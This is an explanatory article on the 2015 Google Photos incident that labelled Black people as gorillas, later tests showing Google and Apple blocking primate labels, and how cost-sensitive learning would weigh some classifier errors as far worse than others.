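# Google Photos labelling Black people as gorillas, and what it shows about treating all errors as equally costly

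## What happened in June 2015, and how the software labelled photos

Google launched Google Photos, a service for storing, sorting and searching pictures, in May 2015. A month later Jacky Alciné, a Brooklyn programmer, found that its software had put pictures of him and a friend, both Black, into an album headed "gorillas". He posted a screenshot on Twitter, and Google apologised. Within days the company had stopped the software from using the word on any photo. The block was still in place when Wired published *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* in 2018.

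The episode has become a standard example in discussions of machine learning, in which software learns a task from examples. It is usually cited as a case of racial bias, but it also shows how badly a common technical assumption can fit people's view of which mistakes matter. Any program that sorts photos will make some mistakes, and engineers commonly train such programs as if all mistakes were equally bad, so that labelling a person as a gorilla counts the same as labelling a dog as a horse. This assumption is known as uniform cost. Whether it caused the Google Photos error is a separate and harder question.

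### The discovery and Google's reply

Google announced Google Photos on 28 May 2015 in *Picture this* (2015), a post by the head of the product, Anil Sabharwal. He wrote that users would not have to tag anything, because the software would group their photos by people, places and things, and a simple search would find their dog or their daughter's birthday party. Executives had shown it finding the Eiffel Tower and particular breeds of dog in carefully staged demonstrations, according to The New York Times' *Google Photos Mistakenly Labels Black People 'Gorillas'* (2015). In ordinary use, the software sometimes took dogs for horses and clocks for hubcaps, and the newspaper's reporter had a picture of a friend's bloody elbow come up as "food".

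On the evening of Sunday 28 June, Alciné, then a 22-year-old freelance web developer, was half-watching the BET Awards on television when a selfie from his friend appeared in the app. He told the story that September in a radio interview, WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015). He noticed that Google had begun sorting his pictures into categories, mostly correctly, including his brother's graduation. Then he found several photos of himself and a friend at a concert under "gorillas". CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans* noted that the screenshot he posted also showed correct groups for airplanes, skyscrapers, bikes and cars.

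"My friend's not a gorilla," he wrote on Twitter. In later tweets, he asked what sort of sample images Google could have collected to get this result. He added, in the text reprinted by Hype Malaysia (2015), "I understand HOW this happens; the problem is moreso on the WHY." He also remarked bitterly that this was how a company determined its target market.

Yonatan Zunger, the chief architect of Google's social network, Google+, answered Alciné's complaint. He swore, told Alciné that this was not how anyone determined a target market, and called the result "100% Not OK". Reports differ on how long he took. Techpoint Africa's *Google's Photo App Accidentally Tagged Blacks As Gorillas* says he replied within an hour. Ars Technica's *Google dev apologizes after Photos app tags black people as gorillas* (2015) and the New York Times both say an hour and a half, and CBS News says he asked to examine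 the account after about two hours. Twitter includes the time of posting in each tweet's ID number. Based on the two tweet addresses that Techpoint Africa printed, Alciné complained at about 9:23 pm New York time and Zunger replied at about 11:08 pm, an hour and three quarters later. Zunger may also have sent an earlier reply.

Zunger asked for permission to look at the data in Alciné's account and promised a fix that evening. That fix did not work, according to USA Today's *Google Photos labeled black people 'gorillas'* (2015), and Google then decided to stop applying the "gorilla" label to any photo. WNYC reports that the solution came 14 hours after the complaint, which would mean late Monday morning, while Ars Technica reports that Zunger confirmed the removal on Tuesday. By Wednesday 1 July, Google was telling The New York Times that it had fixed the problem but was still trying to find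 out what had caused it. The newspaper described the removal as temporary. Rao (2015), in *ICYMI*, reports that Google was still working on fixes that day, which is compatible with the other accounts because removing the label had not corrected the underlying weakness.

Google formally apologised through its spokeswoman Katie Watson, who told USA Today that the company was "appalled and genuinely sorry". She conceded that automatic labelling still needed a great deal of work. Zunger said this work included better recognition of dark-skinned faces and attention to language, which Digital Trends quoted him describing as "words to be careful about in photos of people". In making the second point, Zunger was already treating some wrong labels as worse than others in the first days of the affair.

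### Where the accounts differ

The discrepancy in dates is the easiest to explain. The tweets were posted at half past nine on Sunday evening in New York, when it was already 29 June by Greenwich time. This probably explains why reprints of the tweets carry that date and why Ars Technica placed the discovery on Monday. *Incident 16* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI systems, dates the incident to 3 June. Google Photos existed by then, but the date looks like a mistake, because a classification further down the same entry gives 29 June and nothing in the 2015 reporting supports the earlier day.

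It is less clear who was in the pictures and how many there were. The fullest later account is in Metz (2021), *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist?*, a New York Times article adapted from a book. In that account, a friend sends Alciné a link to snapshots the friend has posted to Google Photos. Alciné clicks on it and finds a folder called "gorillas" containing more than 80 photos he had taken of a Black friend nearly a year earlier, at a concert in Prospect Park. In the 2015 interview, he described going through his own photos, which showed both him and the Black friend.

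Both versions draw on Alciné, whom Metz quotes, but only the tweets from that night and the radio interview from that summer describe the discovery in his own words. They deserve more weight where the versions conflict. One of the tweets reprinted by USA Today mentions "only photos I have with her", which fits pictures of two people. The earlier version is also more plausible because Sabharwal promised in his launch post that the automatic grouping was private to the user. If it was, a friend's link would not have shown Alciné any automatic folders.

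Alciné said in the same tweet that he had cut the results short because they were personal, so the screenshot can't confirm or rule out the figure of 80. Metz is the only one of these sources to give a count, and it may well be right, since selfies from a whole concert could easily come to 80. The AI Incident Database refers to a "black couple", but Alciné's word at the time was "friend".

### Why the label was an insult

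A bloody elbow labelled "food" is funny, or at worst unpleasant. Even a person labelled "dog" can pass as a silly bug, and Zunger recalled that Google had once had that bug, which affected people of all races. Labelling a Black person "gorilla" is different because people have long made that comparison deliberately, and still use it as a taunt. Defenders of slavery and colonial rule likened Africans to apes to argue that they were less than fully human, and writers who claimed to be scientific ranked human groups and put Africans next to the apes. In 1906 the Bronx Zoo in New York exhibited a Congolese man, Ota Benga, in its monkey house.

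Alciné knew this history and told WNYC it was why he was upset. He connected the word with the slave trade, when people were sold like cattle and a supposed likeness to a chimpanzee marked someone as purely Black and so better suited to field work. "Of all derogatory terms to use, that one came up," he said. He had opened his photo album and found a slur as the title over his friend's face, which was harmful even though no one at Google had chosen the word for him.

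A similar case from the month before makes the point more exact. Flickr, a rival photo site, had introduced its own automatic tags, and USA Today reported that these had identified a Black man and a white woman as apes. The wrong label was the same for both. Only in his case did it repeat an old racial insult. So the badness of such an error cannot be read off the label alone, or off the mere fact that the label was wrong; it depends on what the software confused with what, and sometimes on who the person in the photo is. (Flickr's tags also turned concentration camps into "jungle gyms", which insulted nobody's appearance and was dreadful all the same.)

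### How image classifiers of that time worked

A classifier is a program that assigns one or more category names, called labels, to an input, here a photo. Engineers collect many photos whose correct labels they already know, called training photos, and use them to adjust a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers. They do not write rules for what a gorilla looks like. According to Metz, a network can learn to recognise a gorilla by processing thousands of pictures of gorillas.

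The network takes in the pixels of a photo and gives each of the classifier's labels a score, which is its estimate of the probability that the label applies. In the simplest design, the scores for one photo add up to 1, so a higher score for one label leaves less for the others. In another common design, the network scores each label separately as a yes-or-no question, so the same photo can be both "dog" and "beach".

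At the start the adjustable numbers are more or less random and so are the scores. Training improves them by means of a loss function, a rule that turns the classifier's mistakes into a number. The usual choice for competing labels takes the score *p* that the classifier gave to the correct label and computes

loss = −ln *p*

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the correct label got a score of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. At 0.6 it is 0.51, and at 0.1 it is 2.30, so confident mistakes weigh heavily. The training program works out which small change to each of the network's numbers would lower the loss, makes the change, and goes on to the next batch of photos, many thousands of times over. What it tries to make small is the average loss over all the training photos.

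Only the score of the correct label appears in the formula. Take a photo of a person and two classifiers with three labels each (the figures are invented):

| | Score for "person" | Score for "dog" | Score for "gorilla" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| Classifier B | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.51 |

Most people would much rather have A, but the loss function does not distinguish between the two. Training also pushes each wrong label down in proportion to its score, so "gorilla" at 0.35 gets the same push as "dog" at 0.35. This uniform cost means that training does nothing extra to prevent the confusion that would hurt people, though it does not make the classifier more likely to confuse people with gorillas than with dogs.

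Any such reason has to come from people. Yoshua Bengio, a leading researcher in this kind of learning, told WNYC that someone would have to tell the machine why specific mistakes are mistakes, and he thought this would take thousands or millions of examples, not two or three. Fewer may be enough if the aim is only to mark a few confusions as very bad, but he was right that the training photos do not contain this information. The label "person" on a photo gives the network the correct answer but does not indicate which wrong answer would be an outrage.

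A further rule turns scores into the labels users see. The simplest is a threshold, such as showing a label if its score is above 0.8. Albums and search both use these labels, so the "gorillas" album contains the photos that passed the threshold for "gorilla", and a search for gorillas returns the same photos. Users don't see the scores, so a label looks equally certain whether its score was 0.81 or 0.99.

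This last stage can make a single weakness look like a deliberate pattern. A classifier tends to give similar scores to photos of the same two people at one concert, in the same light, so if one photo passes the threshold, many of the others will too. We would therefore expect a single confusion to produce a whole album of wrong labels, whether or not there were 80.

The rarity of gorilla photos makes the problem worse, because a classifier can label nearly every photo correctly and still be wrong nearly every time it uses the label "gorilla". Suppose that users' libraries hold one photo of a gorilla for every 10,000 photos of people, and that a classifier finds every gorilla but also labels one in every 1,000 photos of people "gorilla". It will then apply the label to ten photos of people for each photo of a gorilla.

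### What Google had disclosed about its own system

All of that applies to image classifiers of the period in general. The one good technical account of Google's own, *Improving Photo Search* (Rosenberg, 2013), was published two years before the incident. It describes the neural network behind the photo search that Google had just added to Google+. The network was modelled on the one with which Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto had won the 2012 ImageNet competition, a contest in labelling images. The team began with about 2,000 categories, drawn from popular labels on Google+ Photos, and used 5,000 training images for each. These images came from the web, where a picture of a flower tends to show one flower, carefully framed. Personal photos are more cluttered, but Rosenberg reported that the network still performed well on them.

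It is uncertain how much of this remained in the 2015 app. Rosenberg names no loss function, and neither Sabharwal's launch post nor Google's apology explains how the newer software worked. The Toronto group had trained its network with the logarithmic loss given above, so it is a fair guess that Google's 2013 models used it too, and a weaker guess that its 2015 models did. It is also unknown how the app turned scores into visible labels.

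Rosenberg's post shows how the team judged mistakes. Before launch, it cut the 2,000 categories to the 1,100 most precise. Precision is the share of photos given a label that actually show what the label says. Selecting for it protected against unreliable labels, but it counts every wrong label equally, whatever the photo shows. Rosenberg also wrote with some satisfaction that the errors "often seemed quite reasonable to people". The network had mistaken a donkey for a dog and a banana slug for a snake, which look alike, whereas other systems had mistaken a tree for a dog. Such errors suggest that a network has learned something sensible about shapes, but a resemblance doesn't make a mistake tolerable. A person and a gorilla also look alike, so the June 2015 error would have counted as reasonable by the same test.

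According to Digital Trends, the app also improved by learning from users who removed or changed its labels. That can help with labels for things like horses and hubcaps, but somebody has to see the wrong label first.

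## Google's removal of the label, and what later tests found

Anyone with a picture of a gorilla can check whether Google dropped the label, but it is much harder for outsiders to tell whether the longer-term fixes Zunger promised, such as better recognition of dark-skinned faces, worked.

Google's change was label removal, which means the software no longer applies the label to any photo, even where it would be correct. A milder step is to withhold the label from a doubtful photo while still using it on others. A user who searches for gorillas and gets no results can't tell whether the label was removed, was withheld, or was missing because the software failed to recognise the animal. Testers therefore had to look for a pattern across many searches.

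### Wired's tests in 2018

In January 2018 Wired uploaded about 40,000 images, many of them of animals, to a Google Photos account and searched for the animals by name. The app was good at finding animals, including pandas and poodles, but it returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". Searches for "baboon", "gibbon", "marmoset" and "orangutan" worked, as did "capuchin" and "colobus" unless the tester added the word "monkey".

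The Guardian's *Google's solution to accidental algorithmic racism* (2018) summarised this as a failure to find great apes and monkeys, although the app could find baboons, gibbons and orangutans. The results fit a list of blocked words better than they fit zoological categories, since orangutans are great apes and baboons are monkeys. A classifier that was poor at recognising primates would also have had trouble with gibbons and capuchins, and its success would not have depended on whether someone typed "capuchin" or "capuchin monkey".

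Wired then uploaded 20 photos of chimpanzees and gorillas from two ape charities. Searches for "forest", "jungle" and "zoo" found some of them, so the app had processed at least those photos and labelled their surroundings. Only searches for the animals' names returned nothing.

For a third test, Wired uploaded more than 10,000 images from face-recognition research. A search for "African american" returned a picture of grazing antelope. Searches for "black man" and "black woman" returned black-and-white photographs, which the app had sorted correctly by gender but, as DIYPhotography's *There, I fixed it* also noted, not by skin colour. "Afro" and "African" came closest to finding people with darker skin, though the results were mixed. The test could show which searches for people worked, but not whether the 2015 error would happen again, because with the label switched off no face could appear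 under "gorilla", however badly the classifier had scored it.

A Google spokesperson then confirmed to Wired that the company had removed "gorilla" from searches and image tags after the 2015 incident, and that it was also blocking "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey". The spokesperson added that the technology was "still early and unfortunately it's nowhere near perfect". Accounts differ on when Google blocked the other three words. The Guardian treats them as part of the 2015 response, while DIYPhotography says Google added them more recently. The spokesperson gave a date only for "gorilla", so either could be right.

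Google had not applied the same rule to all its products. Google Lens, a camera app that identifies whatever the user points it at, also could not name a gorilla. Google Assistant, a voice assistant, and Cloud Vision, a paid service for businesses that returns a list of scored labels for each picture, both could. MIT Technology Review's *Google Photos Still Has a Problem with Gorillas* (2018) took this as a sign that the removal was a "shame-faced PR move" confined to one product.

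Cloud Vision's success in Wired's checks shows that Google had a classifier capable of recognising gorillas, so the gap in Google Photos was a choice. But the checks did not measure how often Cloud Vision would label a person as a gorilla, which was the mistake Google feared. A program that applied the label to every photo would pass a test made up entirely of gorilla photos.

### The New York Times test in 2023

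In the next well-known test, in May 2023, The New York Times tried 44 images of people, animals and everyday objects in photo services from four companies. According to PetaPixel's *Google's Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023), Google Photos found the cats and kangaroos but no gorillas. It also found none of the baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys in the collection. The exception among the primates was the lemur, which both Google's and Apple's apps could find.

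| Search in Google Photos | Wired, January 2018 | The New York Times, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Gorilla | Nothing | Nothing |
| Chimpanzee | Nothing | Nothing |
| Monkey | Nothing | Nothing |
| Baboon | Found | Nothing |
| Orangutan | Found | Nothing |
| Gibbon | Found | Not reported |
| Lemur | Not reported | Found |
| Other animals | Pandas and poodles found | Cats and kangaroos found |

The rows for baboons and orangutans suggest, but don't prove, that Google widened the block at some time in those five years. Wired's success in 2018 is solid evidence that the labels were in use then. The New York Times's failure is weaker evidence that they were later blocked, because Wired tested 40,000 images and the Times only 44, which included people and objects. If the Times's collection held one baboon and one orangutan, and the app normally found four out of five photos of each, it would miss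 both about once in 25 attempts (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04) even with no block. The app could also have failed because the photos were different, or because Google had replaced the classifier or raised the score it required for a primate label.

A Google spokesman told The New York Times that the company had prevented the app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape because it had decided that the benefit did not outweigh the risk of harm. Taken literally, this covers baboons and orangutans but not lemurs, which are neither monkeys nor apes and which the app could still find. In 2018 the company had confirmed removing only four words, so it probably did extend the removal to nearly the whole group of animals. However, the spokesman may have been speaking as loosely as The Guardian had, and nothing in the record shows when the change took place.

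An empty search result does not by itself show that a company has blocked a word. prog.world's *Why Google and Apple Photo Search Can't Find Monkeys*, a secondhand account of the same test, reports that Microsoft's OneDrive returned nothing for any animal, so its failure to find a gorilla was no sign of a block. Amazon Photos had the opposite fault, and a search for gorillas brought up almost every primate in the collection. Amazon had evidently left the words in use, but a test of 44 images could not show whether its software would also return people for them in a library of many thousands of photos.

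### Apple Photos

Apple's app behaved much like Google's, finding particular animals accurately apart from most primates. Google admitted removing its label, but Apple declined to comment, so its removal of the labels has to be inferred. The inference is a good one, because the app could plainly recognise animals and the gap was older than the newspaper's test. A blog post from September 2019, *suggested searches in apple photos* (2019), describes a search for "gorilla" on an iPhone that returned no results, although the user had photos of gorillas and found the search useful for ordinary words such as "Halloween".

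In the 2023 test, searching Apple's app for "gorilla" brought up a picture of Gorilla Tape, a brand of adhesive tape, because the app can read printed words in photos. Apple had therefore not banned the word from searches, which suggests that it had instead blocked the label its classifier would have attached to the animal. If prog.world is right, Google's app did not find even the tape, which would fit Google's statement that it had removed the words from searches as well as tags.

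Blocking labels affects only the words on the list. In 2021 Kayser-Bril, in *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, reported on a Berlin lawyer whose iPhone 8 had filed pictures of Black characters under "Tier", the German for "animal". AlgorithmWatch, for which Kayser-Bril wrote, compared one of these pictures with a version altered slightly to give the characters lighter skin. Apple's software labelled both versions "People", but only the darker one "Animal". Kayser-Bril tested the same pair in Google's Cloud Vision, which labelled only the darker version "Mammal". AlgorithmWatch also tested more cartoon characters in Cloud Vision, and in most cases adding a dark overlay to the skin changed a human label to an animal one. A director at Google called the result unacceptable and said that several teams were investigating.

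Changing nothing but the skin colour is a better way to find the cause of a wrong label than counting blank pages, and it was possible only because "animal" and "mammal" were still in use. However, the experiment used only a few drawings, which a classifier may treat differently from photographs. Apple's labels were also erratic in general. A white colleague of Kayser-Bril's said that her children had come up as "Animal" too. The experiment shows that skin colour could push a Google classifier towards an animal label six years after the apology, but not how often this happened in people's real photos.

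For Apple, there is at least one case with a real photo. In *Dear Apple Photos*, published by PetaPixel in April 2025, the photographer William Damien described searching his iPhone for "dog", as he often did to find pictures of his wife's late dog. The results included a portrait of his late grandmother, a Black woman from Ghana. The black-and-white photo showed her resting with her eyes closed, and he had edited it to bring out the darkness of her skin against a white shirt. He thought this had probably caused the error, which is plausible, but he did not test it by searching again with a lighter version.

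Only one of the library's several pictures of her was affected, but the insult was lasting because Apple gave him no way to mark the result as wrong. Every search for "dog" would bring up the portrait again unless he deleted it. Damien pointed out that the word was both wrong and derogatory, as the label had been in 2015. Apple can block "gorilla" without many users noticing, but "dog" must be one of the most useful search terms in the app.

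### Google Photos since 2024

In May 2024, after the newspaper's test, Google announced Ask Photos, which uses the company's large AI model, Gemini, to answer questions people ask about their photo library in ordinary sentences. Selier (2024) explained in *Ask Photos* that the software plans how to answer a question, searches the library for keywords and for broader ideas such as "themed birthday party", and then has Gemini examine the photos it has found and choose which to show. Because Gemini can examine the picture itself, it could in principle recognise a gorilla in a photo that has never had the label. Selier also mentioned "layers of safeguards" to keep the answers appropriate, but did not say which subjects they cover.

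Google built its classic search into Ask Photos after early users complained that Ask Photos was slow and found too few pictures for simple requests. According to the company's help page, *Use Ask Photos for photos, information & assistance*, a search starts with a page of relevant results, which is usually enough for a word like "dog", and Gemini keeps working in the background if the question is complex. A person who types "gorilla" with Ask Photos switched on may therefore be relying mostly on the classic search, and any block in it may still apply.

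Complaints continued, and in March 2026 Google began rolling out a switch that brings back classic search by itself (Android Authority, *Google Photos can finally remember how much you don't want to use*, 2026). By July the switch was at the top of the results page (Digital Trends, *Google Photos adds a quick toggle between AI and classic search*). Ask Photos was still mainly a search tool in November 2026, when Siddiqui and AssembleDebug found unreleased code that would also let it edit pictures and make albums (*Google Photos could finally learn to do your photo chores*, 2026). Users now have two kinds of search, and either might treat the word "gorilla" differently from the app The New York Times tried.

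Nobody seems to have published a test of primate searches in either of them. Museum of Failure's *Google PHOTOS* says that Google Photos still does not label gorillas "nearly a decade later", but the newest source it lists is the New York Times report of 2023. The closest thing to newer evidence is in Shah (2026), *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature*, which mentions people who say that Ask Photos struggles to find a monkey at the zoo. This does not prove that the block survives, because Ask Photos also misses animals that Google is not known to block. PhoneArena reported on a man with more than 400 pictures of birds, for whom Ask Photos found six, and none when he asked for a kookaburra, though classic search did find his kookaburras.

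A search can also return no results for other innocent reasons. WTOP News' advice column *Data Doctors* (2026) blames the app's confidence threshold, which can hide a correct match if its score is too low. This is the columnist's explanation, not Google's. Android Authority has also described a bug, since fixed, that made the app return nothing for valid searches.

Google still blocks some words. In August 2026 a user found that "weed", "cannabis", "marijuana" and "joints" returned nothing from his own photos, as Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) reported. Ask Photos refused the searches, and he said that classic search also failed, but "hemp" brought up the pictures he wanted. Wired had found the same pattern with "capuchin" and "capuchin monkey", where the app could find photos under one name but not the other. Android Authority attributed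 the refusal to safety filters meant for Gemini's conversations, but acknowledged that this did not explain why classic search failed. The case is not direct evidence about gorillas, but it makes it plausible that a block on primate words could exist in 2026 in both kinds of search, perhaps for different reasons.

A new test would not be difficult. It would need several clear photos of each primate, and of other animals for comparison, and the tester would have to run each search once in Ask Photos and once in classic search. Searching for pairs such as "capuchin" and "capuchin monkey" would help show whether a search fails because the word is blocked or because the classifier is weak. Searching for a description that avoids the name, such as "large black ape", would also help, though "ape" may be blocked too. The tester should record the location, because Google does not offer Ask Photos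 everywhere. Engadget's *Google's Ask Photos feature isn't available in Texas and Illinois* reported that it was missing in those two states.

### What a block hides

Even a careful test of this kind would show only whether Google still blocks the words, not whether the classifier still confuses Black people with gorillas. Google could have removed the label from the classifier, so that no photo gets a score for it. It could instead have discarded the label before users see it, or made the search box return nothing for the word. Users would see the same result in all three cases. In the last two, the classifier might still be giving photos of people high scores for "gorilla", or it might have stopped years ago.

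The block is poor evidence of how well Google's classifier worked, though reporters have treated it as evidence. PetaPixel wrote in 2023 that Google Photos "has not fixed anything", and The Guardian took the lack of a better remedy after two years as a sign of how immature the technology was. Both may have been right about the technology at the time, but a company might keep a label switched off because the classifier still makes the error, or because it makes the error extremely rarely and the company will not accept even that. Google's classifier probably improved between 2015 and 2023, since image recognition as a whole improved greatly, but the empty search results are not evidence either way.

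Researchers can partly get round this problem by testing products in which the label still works. They could send photos of people to Cloud Vision and count how many it labelled as gorillas. Google may use a different classifier there, so the result would not carry over directly to Google Photos. The test would also need a very large number of photos. If a classifier mislabels a proportion *p* of photos, the chance that it gets *n* photos right in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This chance is 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. So a researcher who tried 10,000 photos of Black people and saw no errors could say, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate was below about 3 in 10,000.

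That is little reassurance for a service of this size. According to Selier, users uploaded more than 6 billion photos a day to Google Photos in 2024. One error per million photos would mean about 6,000 wrong labels a day, and a researcher would need to test about 3 million photos of people without finding a single error to rule out a rate that high. Google could measure the error rate much more easily by running its classifier with the label on, hiding the results from users, and having staff check every photo of a consenting volunteer that scored highly for "gorilla". It does not appear to have published any such figure.

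## Writing down what each error costs

However low an error rate is, a company can't decide whether to accept it without knowing how bad the errors are. Six thousand wrong labels a day would be a nuisance if they all gave the wrong breed of terrier, but a scandal if they were slurs. To compare the two, someone has to put a number on how bad each kind of mistake is, as statisticians have long done. In *Loss*, a history of the idea of error in machine learning, Campolo (2025) finds the statistical use of the word "loss" in a 1939 paper by Abraham Wald, who noted that in industrial production people can often express the importance of an error in money. Mistakes in photo labels have no set prices, but the arithmetic works with any numbers that express how much worse one mistake is than another.

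### The cost table and the rule for choosing a label

A cost table gives the cost of putting each label on a photo of each true category. Each entry is written *C*(true category, label given), so *C*(person, "gorilla") is the cost of labelling a person as a gorilla, and *C*(gorilla, "person") is the cost of the reverse mistake. These two costs may be very different. The theory here follows *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), although that paper lists the label first and the true category second.

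When the software has to choose a label, it doesn't know the true category, so it can't just look up the cost. It does have the scores. The expected cost of a label is its cost in each possible case, multiplied by the probability of that case and added up:

expected cost of label *L* = sum over all categories *t* of *p*(*t*) × *C*(*t*, *L*)

where *p*(*t*) is the score for category *t*. The software works this out for every label and chooses the one with the lowest result.

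The best decision can be to act as if the less likely possibility were true. Elkan gives the example of a bank deciding whether to approve a credit card payment. The bank earns 2% of a legitimate payment and loses the full amount of a fraudulent one. Refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20. The bank should therefore refuse a $1,000 payment once the probability of fraud exceeds about 3.8%, even if the payment is probably legitimate.

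The simplest cost table is uniform, with 0 for the right label and 1 for any wrong one. The formula then gives the sum of all the scores except *L*'s. Because the scores add up to 1, this sum is 1 − *p*(*L*), which is lowest for the label with the highest score. Picking the highest score still implies a judgement about costs, because it is the best rule only if every mistake is equally bad.

The calculation is slightly different if the classifier scores each label separately as a yes-or-no question. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021) recommends this design for tagging, since one picture can show a cat, a dog, a donkey and a rooster. Say a wrong label costs *a* and a missing label costs *b*. Applying a label with score *p* has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *a*, and leaving it off has an expected cost of *p* × *b*. Applying it is therefore better when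 *p* is above *a*/(*a* + *b*).

If a wrong label is as bad as a missing one, the threshold should be 0.5. If it is four times as bad, the threshold should be 0.8, because 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. An app that used 0.8 for every label would require more confidence than one that used 0.5, but it would require no more for "gorilla" than for "hubcap".

### A photo scored 0.55 for "gorilla"

Suppose that a classifier has only two labels and gives a photo a score of 0.55 for "gorilla" and 0.45 for "person". With equal costs, the expected cost of "gorilla" is 0.45 and that of "person" is 0.55, so the software chooses "gorilla". Now suppose that someone has written down these costs, which are invented:

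| True category | Labelled "person" | Labelled "gorilla" |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 0 | 1,000 |
| Gorilla | 1 | 0 |

The expected cost of "gorilla" is now 0.45 × 1,000 = 450, and that of "person" is 0.55 × 1 = 0.55. The software should choose "person", even though the photo is more likely to show a gorilla. If *p* is the score for "person", "gorilla" has the lower expected cost only when 1,000 × *p* < 1 − *p*, so *p* must be below 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

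It may seem worrying that the answer depends on an invented number. But for this photo, any ratio above 0.55/0.45, or about 1.2, would give the same result. Someone who thought the insult only twice as bad as the reverse mistake would also choose "person". The exact ratio matters more as the score for "gorilla" rises:

| Score for "gorilla" | "Person" is the better choice if the insult is worse by a factor of more than |
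|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1.2 |
| 0.80 | 4 |
| 0.90 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 99 |
| 0.999 | 999 |

At the bottom of the table, the quality of the scores matters too. However well the costs are chosen, the rule works only if the scores near the decision threshold are well calibrated, meaning that they match actual frequencies. With a ratio of 1,000 to 1, a photo scored 0.9995 for "gorilla" gets that label, at an expected cost of 0.5. If one in a hundred photos with that score actually showed people, the true expected cost would be 10, and the software should have chosen "person".

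The choice changes because the two costs differ, not because they are large. If both mistakes cost 1,000, the expected costs are 450 for "gorilla" and 550 for "person", and the software chooses "gorilla" again. *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues, 2021) proves more generally that costs taken from a tree of categories never change the choice when one label has a score above 0.5. In such a tree, spaniels and terriers might meet at "dog", and dogs and gorillas higher up at "mammal". The cost of confusing two categories is the height at which their branches meet, so it is the same in both directions.

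Unequal costs can change which label the software chooses when no label has a high score. Suppose the scores are 0.40 for "gorilla", 0.35 for "spaniel" and 0.25 for "terrier", that confusing the two dogs costs 1, and that confusing either with a gorilla costs 2. The expected costs are 1.20 for "gorilla", 1.05 for "spaniel" and 1.15 for "terrier". The software chooses "spaniel" because the photo probably shows some kind of dog.

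A tree is a convenient way to fill in a large cost table, but would be a bad way to fill in this one. A tree based on biology puts people and gorillas close together, so labelling a person as a gorilla would get one of the lowest costs. Zhang and colleagues warn about the same problem with snakes. Rattlesnakes and garter snakes may be close relatives, but mistaking a rattlesnake for a garter snake could be deadly.

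### What the numbers in the table mean

The numbers do not need a unit. Elkan points out that multiplying every entry by the same positive number leaves all the decisions unchanged, so costs of 1,000 and 1 have the same effect as 1 and 0.001. People filling in the table only have to say how many times worse one mistake is than another. With two labels and a cost of 0 for each right answer, they need only one ratio.

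In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a classifier gives a 20% probability that a mushroom is a deadly death cap. They set the cost of eating a death cap at infinity, which makes the expected cost of eating this mushroom infinite too, so the better choice is to throw it away. That is sound at 20%, but the answer would be the same at one in a billion, and nobody could ever eat a mushroom. An infinite cost for labelling a person "gorilla" would likewise amount to removing the label, because a classifier of the usual kind never gives "person" a score of exactly zero.

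People can also make the mistake of measuring a cost table's entries from different baselines. Elkan found this mistake in a table published with a well-known dataset on German loan applicants. The table assigned a cost of 1 to refusing a customer who would have repaid, 5 to lending to one who defaulted, and 0 to the two correct decisions. But a refusal leaves the bank's cash unchanged whoever the applicant is, so in cash terms both kinds of refusal should have the same cost. Elkan compared two groups of four customers. In the first group, there is one customer for each of the four outcomes, so the bank gains 1 from the repaid loan and loses 5 on the default, a net loss of 4. In the second, all four customers receive loans and repay them, so the bank gains 4. The bank is 8 better off with the second group, but the table puts the difference at 6.

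The faulty table still leads to the right decisions. With either way of counting, the bank should lend when five times the probability of default is less than the probability of repayment. The table is wrong only about how much money the bank has made. The photo table above is of the same type, because it sets the cost of every right label at 0. Each entry is how much worse a label is than the right label for the same photo. That is enough for choosing labels or comparing two classifiers on the same photos, but the total does not measure what the labelling is worth to users.

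One entry may also have to cover very different cases, such as Flickr's two "ape" tags, only one of which repeated a racial insult. Elkan allows costs to vary from case to case, for example with the size of a credit card payment. A bank knows the size of the payment, but photo software would have to guess a person's race from the picture, which would bring errors and objections of its own. It would be simpler to use the worst case's cost for everyone. This would mean some extra caution with photos of white people, which would do little harm.

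### Why accuracy hides the problem

Accuracy is the share of photos that the classifier labels correctly. Suppose that a classifier labels a million photos and ten of its mistakes are people labelled as gorillas. Those ten mistakes lower its accuracy by 0.001 percentage points, which would vanish in rounding. But if each costs 1,000 and confusing two breeds of dog costs 1, the ten together weigh as much as 10,000 confusions of dog breeds. Someone who picked a classifier by its accuracy could easily pick the worse one, as in this invented comparison over a million photos:

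| | Dog breeds confused | People labelled "gorilla" | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier C | 50,000 | 0 | 95.000% | 50,000 |
| Classifier D | 45,000 | 10 | 95.499% | 55,000 |

Classifier D is about half a percentage point more accurate, but its total cost is 10% higher.

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about decisions with two possible answers. It shows that ranking classifiers by accuracy is the same as ranking them by total cost with both kinds of error weighted equally. In criminal sentencing, this would treat wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad. In prostate cancer screening, it would treat a missed cancer, which may kill, as no worse than a false alarm, which may lead to needless treatment and erectile dysfunction.

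Accuracy remains popular, though few people would defend the weights it gives to different errors if they saw them written down. Flores and colleagues used a language model to record how 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences evaluated classifiers that choose between two answers. Accuracy was the most common measure at both ICML, a leading machine learning conference, and FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. More than half the relevant papers at each used it. The language model may have misread some papers, but probably not enough to change the conclusion that accuracy is widely used.

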